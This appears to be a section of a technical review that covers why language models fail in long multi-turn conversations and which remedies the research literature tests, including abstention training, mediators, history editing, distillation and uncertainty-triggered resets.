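Rankings change more when the multi-turn test adds a new demand. GPT-4.1-mini beat o4-mini by about 4 points without hints but lost by 13 with them, apparently because it was worse at using feedback. In StaminaBench, the scaffold that worked best for GLM-5 without retries was far from the best with them. Rankings are also likely to change when agents differ in consistency, because a best-of-four score favours an agent whose results vary between attempts.

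### What to report with a multi-turn score

A multi-turn score is much easier to interpret if researchers also report:

- a single-round score for the same tasks, with the same scaffold and number of attempts, and a version with the reworded messages combined into one;
- the pass rate in each round among attempts that reached it, with rounds that no agent attempted counted separately;
- how many tasks changed from success to failure and how many changed the other way, since a net loss of four tasks could mean four losses or twelve losses and eight gains;
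- how many runs ended because of a time, token or tool-call limit;
- whether the agent could see test results or receive hints, and whether their source had access to the solution;
- which model or script played the user, and whether the results hold with a different one.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend that researchers making claims about real users run the broad comparison with simulators, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Researchers can report whether the agents' ranking and main conclusions stay the same with real users.

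## Why a history of earlier turns causes failures, and what reduces them

Compounding and scoring can't explain every failure in a long conversation. Even after the simulated user had repeated every requirement, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than it did without the earlier turns.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why earlier turns cause failures. Models may guess before they have enough information and then stick to the guess. They may misread what a terse user wants. Or their own earlier replies may mislead them, whether or not those replies contain a guess. These explanations overlap, since a text-only model's early guess can do harm later only if it stays in the conversation. But they suggest different remedies, such as training the model to wait, rewriting the user's messages, or removing old replies. Most of the evidence comes from sharded conversations without tools,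 so it applies less directly to agents.

### Training models not to guess

Laban and colleagues found that models did worse when they answered early, but this is only a correlation. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether answering early causes the failures by training models to hold back from doing so.

Li, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making rewarded behaviour more likely. If only correct answers earn a reward, the model loses nothing by guessing. They therefore mixed two kinds of sharded conversation. In 90% of them, the user revealed everything, and the model earned a reward for a correct final answer. In the other 10%, the user stopped early, and the model earned a reward only if it wrote "Abstain." The conversations started at two messages and got longer,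 up to five, each time the average reward reached 80% of its level on complete problems.

After Qwen3-8B was trained only on maths and code, its average accuracy in sharded conversations on maths, code, database and function-calling tasks rose from 50.6% to 60.6%. On average, it did no worse when it received the same tasks in one message. (The paper's headline figures, 62.6% and 75.1%, are ratios of sharded to single-message scores, not accuracy.) When information was missing, the model recognized this 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5% before training.

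Results for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, separate the effect of the abstention reward from that of multi-turn training. Before training, the model's sharded score was 58.8% of its single-message score. Training on multi-turn conversations without the abstention reward raised this to 64.3%, and adding the reward raised it to 71.9%. But when half of the training conversations were unanswerable, the ratio fell to 27.4%, because the model had learned to abstain even when it had all the information it needed.

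These results support the early-guess explanation. They also fit the idea that a model's earlier replies mislead it, since a model that abstains puts fewer wrong answers into its history.

Prompting a model to wait before answering is much less effective than training it to wait. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3-8B to defer its answer until it had all the information, but its accuracy on sharded maths rose only from 65.9% to 67.0%. A similar warning had barely helped GPT-4o.

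### Intent mismatch

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* argues that the model can do the task but misunderstands the user. It splits the probability of a response into two parts:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C), summed over every possible intent I.

C is the conversation so far, I is what the user might want, and R is the response. P(I | C) represents working out what the user wants (inference), and P(R | I) represents doing the task once that is clear (execution). For example, a model that understands 60% of requests and solves 90% of those would get about 54% right.

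The paper argues that in a long conversation, a model's ability to carry out a task stays roughly constant while its ability to infer what the user wants gets worse. Terse users leave things out, and the same few words can mean different things from different people, so the model assumes they want what an average user would want. The paper concludes that scaling can't close this gap, because a larger model would only get better at predicting the average user. It cites as evidence that models of all sizes in the original sharded tests kept roughly 60% of their single-message performance.

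Missing information can explain a wrong answer halfway through a sharded conversation, but not one at the end. By then the user has revealed every detail, and models did nearly as well with those details in one list as with the original instruction.

The paper partly concedes this in a later section, which says the model usually has the facts but can't tell how the user wants them applied. That would be a failure to combine the information, and a better model might well avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues' results show that training helps. The 60% figure also isn't constant, since the models in the original tests kept about 50% to 66% of their performance.

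The equation also holds only if the rest of the conversation has no effect on the model's answer once the user's request is clear to the model. GPT-4o's 14-point loss after a full recap suggests that this condition is not met. The argument is stronger for real users, who may never supply the missing detail.

### A mediator between the user and the model

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* proposes a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The assistant that does the task receives only this request. Another model writes a short list of rules for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. This model needs only five examples per task.

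The table shows average scores over four tasks, with five runs each.

| Model | One message | Sharded | Sharded, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper gives GPT-5.2's single-message average as 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss for each model but required an extra model call per reply. It isn't clear that inferring the user's intent caused the recovery, because the mediator also removes all of the assistant's earlier replies, leaving the assistant with only the rewritten request. The first rule in the paper's sample list is for the mediator to use only what the user provided and ignore the AI's responses.

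A plain list of the user's details might work even better. In Laban and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini averaged 84.4 on the same four tasks when it received the shards as a list, 10 points more than with the mediator. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different runs and the list used the researchers' edited wording.

The gains were by far the largest on Actions, at 40 to 46 points. An answer on this task fails if it contains only the newest call, and an assistant that receives one complete request naturally writes all the calls together.

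The paper also tested two memory methods with GPT-4o-mini. Storing and retrieving facts raised its average from 53.6 to 56.5, and summarizing the conversation raised it to 54.7. These small gains are evidence against simple forgetting as the main cause of the failures.

### Replacing every reply with "Acknowledged"

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) edited the model's own replies in finished conversations to test whether those replies cause its later failures. They ran 627 sharded instructions from six task families on five models. They scored only the final answer, whereas Laban and colleagues had counted the best attempt.

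All five models scored lower in sharded conversations than with the full instruction: GPT-5.6 Luna by 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 by 16.4, GPT-4o by 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 by 21.1 and Qwen3-14B by 22.4. Grok lost more than Luna despite having the highest score with the full instruction. The losses were large on Actions and database queries for every model and smallest on summaries. Losses on code and maths varied more between models.

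Li, Li and colleagues then replaced every reply except the last with the single word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model write a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score on a scale of 0 to 1 rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041). This is about a seventh of the average loss from sharding, so the content of old replies explains only a small part of that loss on average.

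The average includes a gain of 22.3 points on Actions and a loss of 13.3 on code. Without Actions, the other five tasks lost about 1 point on average. The gain on Actions may come partly from the scoring, as with the mediator, because a model that has written no calls yet has to write them all in its final answer. Scores on code may have fallen because the model lost a useful draft.

DeepSeek's score fell by 14.9 points, which means the other four models gained about 7 on average. On the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these results would probably have changed without the edit, because the model wrote a new answer.

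Replacing a long reply with one word also shortens the conversation, which might help by itself. In a separate comparison of 264 conversations, Li, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The single word raised scores by 6.9 points and the repeated word by 6.8, so the shorter history does not seem to explain the gain. The control is imperfect because it matches words instead of tokens, and a reply that repeats one word hundreds of times is unusual.

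### Editing one reply at a time

If some replies help and others hurt, deleting them all also removes the helpful ones. Li, Li and colleagues edited replies one at a time, in a procedure they call Turn Surgery. They replaced one reply with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages and had the model regenerate everything it wrote after that point. They did this for each earlier reply in 237 conversations, making 1,440 edits in total.

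In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one edit improved the final score. Among those with right-or-wrong answers, 48.4% had an edit that turned the failure into a success. Of the individual edits, 31.5% helped, 10.8% hurt and 57.6% changed nothing (averaged so that each conversation counts equally).

The 63.7% is easy to misread because some of the conversations would probably have improved without any edits. The researchers chose 237 conversations in which the model had done well with the full instruction and badly with the sharded version, and a model that fails a task it can often solve is likely to do better on another try. Each conversation also had about six tries. If an unedited rerun had a 15% chance of doing better, six independent reruns would include at least one improvement 62% of the time.

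The results varied even at temperature zero. When Li, Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

They therefore added a control for Qwen3-14B, using 40 of the selected conversations. For each of 219 edits, they also regenerated the rest of the conversation with the original reply left in place. The edited versions scored 8.5 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Compared with the unedited reruns, 57 edits helped, 35 hurt and 127 made no difference. As evidence that individual replies can cause failures, this result is much better than the 63.7% figure, although it comes from one model.

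The unedited rerun controls for the benefit of a second try, but not for the effect of choosing conversations that had gone wrong. Replacing every reply in the same 40 conversations raised scores by 35.8 points over that rerun, compared with 2.7 points across all conversations and models. Clearing the history seems to help much more after a failure than as a general policy.

No simple rule identifies the harmful replies. A reply's distance from the final message had almost no relation to the effect of editing it. Li, Li and colleagues also measured internal signals in Qwen3-14B, but none reliably identified harmful replies across tasks. The replay assumes that the user would have sent the same messages whatever the model replied, but a real person might not have.

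### A planted wrong answer

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of a misleading reply without splitting up the task. They gave Qwen3-8B complete maths problems, which it normally solved 90.2% of the time, and inserted a wrong solution as if the model had written it earlier. Accuracy fell to 33.0%. When the same wrong number appeared as a hint from the user, accuracy was 63.1%.

The model had the whole problem, so missing details or a vague request can't explain these drops. The results strongly support the idea that earlier replies can mislead a model. They don't show that models give their own replies more weight than the user's messages, because the planted reply was a solution while the user's message was only a hint. Planted errors are also more damaging than the average reply, since many real replies are correct or harmless.

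### Old replies in real conversations

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) studied 350 real chats of 5 to 10 exchanges. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered the users' later messages with different amounts of history, and GPT-5 compared the answers with those written from the full history.

For three of the four models, answers were about as good as with the full history when one-sentence summaries replaced the earlier replies, or when the model saw only the latest exchange. These shorter histories used roughly an eighth of the text. Keeping only the user's messages worked about as well as the full history for just one model, and removing the whole history always made the answers worse. The standard for "about as good" was fairly generous, because it allowed small but statistically significant losses.

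Much of the history was unnecessary because 36.4% of the later messages made sense by themselves. Others depended on a particular reply. For instance, one user asked for references and then wrote that "the second one is not working."

Huang and colleagues also looked for errors that spread from one reply to the next, which they call context pollution. In one conversation, the user asked for a program that groups data with one method, UMAP, and later asked for another, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting that suited only UMAP, causing a bug. Claude Haiku 4.5 found pollution in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's turns and 39.3% of conversations.

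To test whether the content of earlier replies caused the errors, the researchers took the 96 flagged turns in the three most common categories and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text or code of the same length. All 96 errors disappeared. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers reran only the flagged turns and didn't also rerun them with the original history, so some errors might have disappeared anyway. Replacement text such as an encyclopedia passage also contains no t-SNE setting or invented fact to carry over, so those errors were almost certain to disappear.

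Huang and colleagues found that hiding the model's earlier replies partly restored accuracy on sharded maths problems. They also trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether to keep those replies. With the classifier, the model kept over 99% of its full-history performance while using 87% of the tokens. The reduction in tokens was small, and the classifier wasn't good at predicting when the replies would help. This is consistent with Turn Surgery, where harmful replies were also difficult to identify.

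### Training a model to answer as if it had the full instruction

Lin and colleagues trained models to resist their earlier replies with a method called canonical-context distillation. Two copies of the same model take part. The teacher, which doesn't change, sees the full instruction, and the student sees the sharded conversation with all its old replies. The student writes a final answer, and at each token both copies assign probabilities to what could come next. Training reduces the difference between them:

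loss = average over t of KL( student(· | conversation, y₍<t₎) ‖ teacher(· | full instruction, y₍<t₎) ).

Here y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer the student has already generated, and KL measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities and is zero when they match. Suppose the student has generated "Jay will be ready in". The teacher, which is given the whole snowball problem, might assign a high probability to "five", while the student still assigns a higher probability to "three" because of its earlier answer. Training raises the probability that the student assigns to "five".

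Training Qwen3-8B on about 6,000 maths conversations raised its accuracy on sharded maths from 65.9% to 82.5%. This closed about two thirds of the gap to its single-message accuracy, which stayed at 90.2%. Its average over six tasks rose from 41.7 to 55.1, although it had trained only on maths. With a wrong solution planted in the history, it solved 89.3% of the problems, up from 33.0% before training. Ordinary training on correct final answers, using the same conversations, left its accuracy on sharded maths at 65.9%.

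The gains varied more across tasks for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which improved by only 1.7 points on sharded maths but by 15.9 on the other tasks. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so users of a closed model can't apply it themselves. A model trained to rely less on its earlier replies might also ignore useful ones. A small check found no sign of this, but it covered only one kind of case.

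In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also trained the replies in the middle of the conversation. For those turns, the teacher saw the user's messages so far but none of the model's earlier replies. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in sharded conversations rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, and its single-message score on each task stayed within 2.3 points of the original.

Both results contradict the claim that training can't close the gap, because the models improved without any new information about the user. They also fit the explanation that misleading earlier replies cause the failures, especially since the trained model handled planted errors so well. But the teacher in Lin and colleagues' method receives a tidy instruction as well as a clean history, so the student may also have learned to combine scattered details.

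### Restarting when the model becomes uncertain

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, automated Laban and colleagues' advice to start a new conversation with a complete request. Their system, ERGO, watches for a sudden rise in the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy:

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v), summed over every possible next token v.

H is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and it grows as the probability spreads over more options. ERGO averages H over each reply. If the average rises by more than a set amount from one reply to the next, the model rewrites the user's messages as a single prompt and answers it in a new conversation. Each reset requires two extra model calls, and the rewriting can lose details.

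The reported gains are large. The table shows scores averaged over five tasks. The last column is calculated from the reported frequency of resets and an average of six shards per question.

| Model | Sharded | With ERGO | Questions per reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 75.6 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 77.2 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3 | 71.8 | 4.8 |
| Phi-4 | 36.4 | 59.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 50.9 | 0.8 |

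Resets can't account for all of this improvement. GPT-4o reset about once in every 8.5 questions, so even if every reset turned a complete failure into a perfect answer, its score would rise by only about 12 points, but it rose by 24. The gains for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini are also larger than their resets could produce. Llama reset about ten times as often as GPT-4o but gained slightly less.

The baseline is a likely reason, because Khalid and colleagues copied the sharded scores from Laban and colleagues instead of running that condition themselves. Differences in the questions, the simulated user or the model versions could have raised the ERGO scores.

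A comparison of reset triggers within the same setup gives better evidence. On function calls, Llama gained 12.5 points when uncertainty triggered the resets, 4.5 when they came at random and 8.5 when they came after every five shards. The timing of a reset may therefore matter, although each test used only 50 questions.

When Lin and colleagues used a reset-then-answer prompt with Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on sharded maths rose from 65.9% to 72.8%. This gain was larger than the gain from asking the model to wait, but less than half the gain from distillation.

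Resetting removes old replies and gathers the user's details into one place, so its success doesn't reveal which of the two was the problem.

### Keeping digressions in a separate branch

Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025), in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, tested a way to keep irrelevant material out of the history. Their tool works like version control for code. The user saves the conversation, explores an idea in a separate copy, and then returns to the saved version. The user can also bring selected messages back from the copy.

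The study used 30 programming scenarios with deliberate digressions. In one, a developer asks about a dashboard that loads slowly because it makes too many database queries, then discusses whether to rewrite the interface in another framework, and finally returns to the database problem. GPT-4 answered the last question after receiving either the whole conversation or a version with the digressions removed, and a separate GPT-4 session rated the answers from 1 to 10.

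Branching raised the average rating from 8.46 to 8.67. Focus rose from 8.70 to 9.10 and use of relevant context from 7.37 to 7.87, but accuracy barely changed (9.03 to 9.07). Branching also cut the context for the final question from 31 messages to 13, which reduces the cost of each call. The gains are small given that the test included planted distractions, and the user has to recognize a digression before starting it. Because branching leaves out the user's messages as well as the model's, the result suggests that irrelevant history in general hurts performance, but doesn't show that the model's own replies have a special effect.

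### When the history includes files

Removing old replies doesn't undo a coding agent's edits. It also can't prevent the kind of damage that Laban, Schnabel and Neville found in edited documents, because each of those edits began in a new session, with no old replies to remove.

Coding agents therefore need remedies that address the files and the requirements. One is to run cumulative tests after every change and show the agent which ones failed. This helped GLM-5 greatly in StaminaBench, and it works whatever caused the mistake. But if the tests still include one for a replaced rule, an agent trying to pass them all may bring back the old behaviour.

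Another way to reduce failures is to keep a list of the requirements currently in force. In EvoCode-Bench, missing requirements caused far more failures than regressions did, so such a list might prevent more failures than tests of old features would. But an agent that writes its own list can get it wrong, as Llama-3.1-8B usually did in StateWise. Even an accurate list helps only if the agent's main problem is knowing what to do, which was not the case in AdaPlanBench's household tasks.
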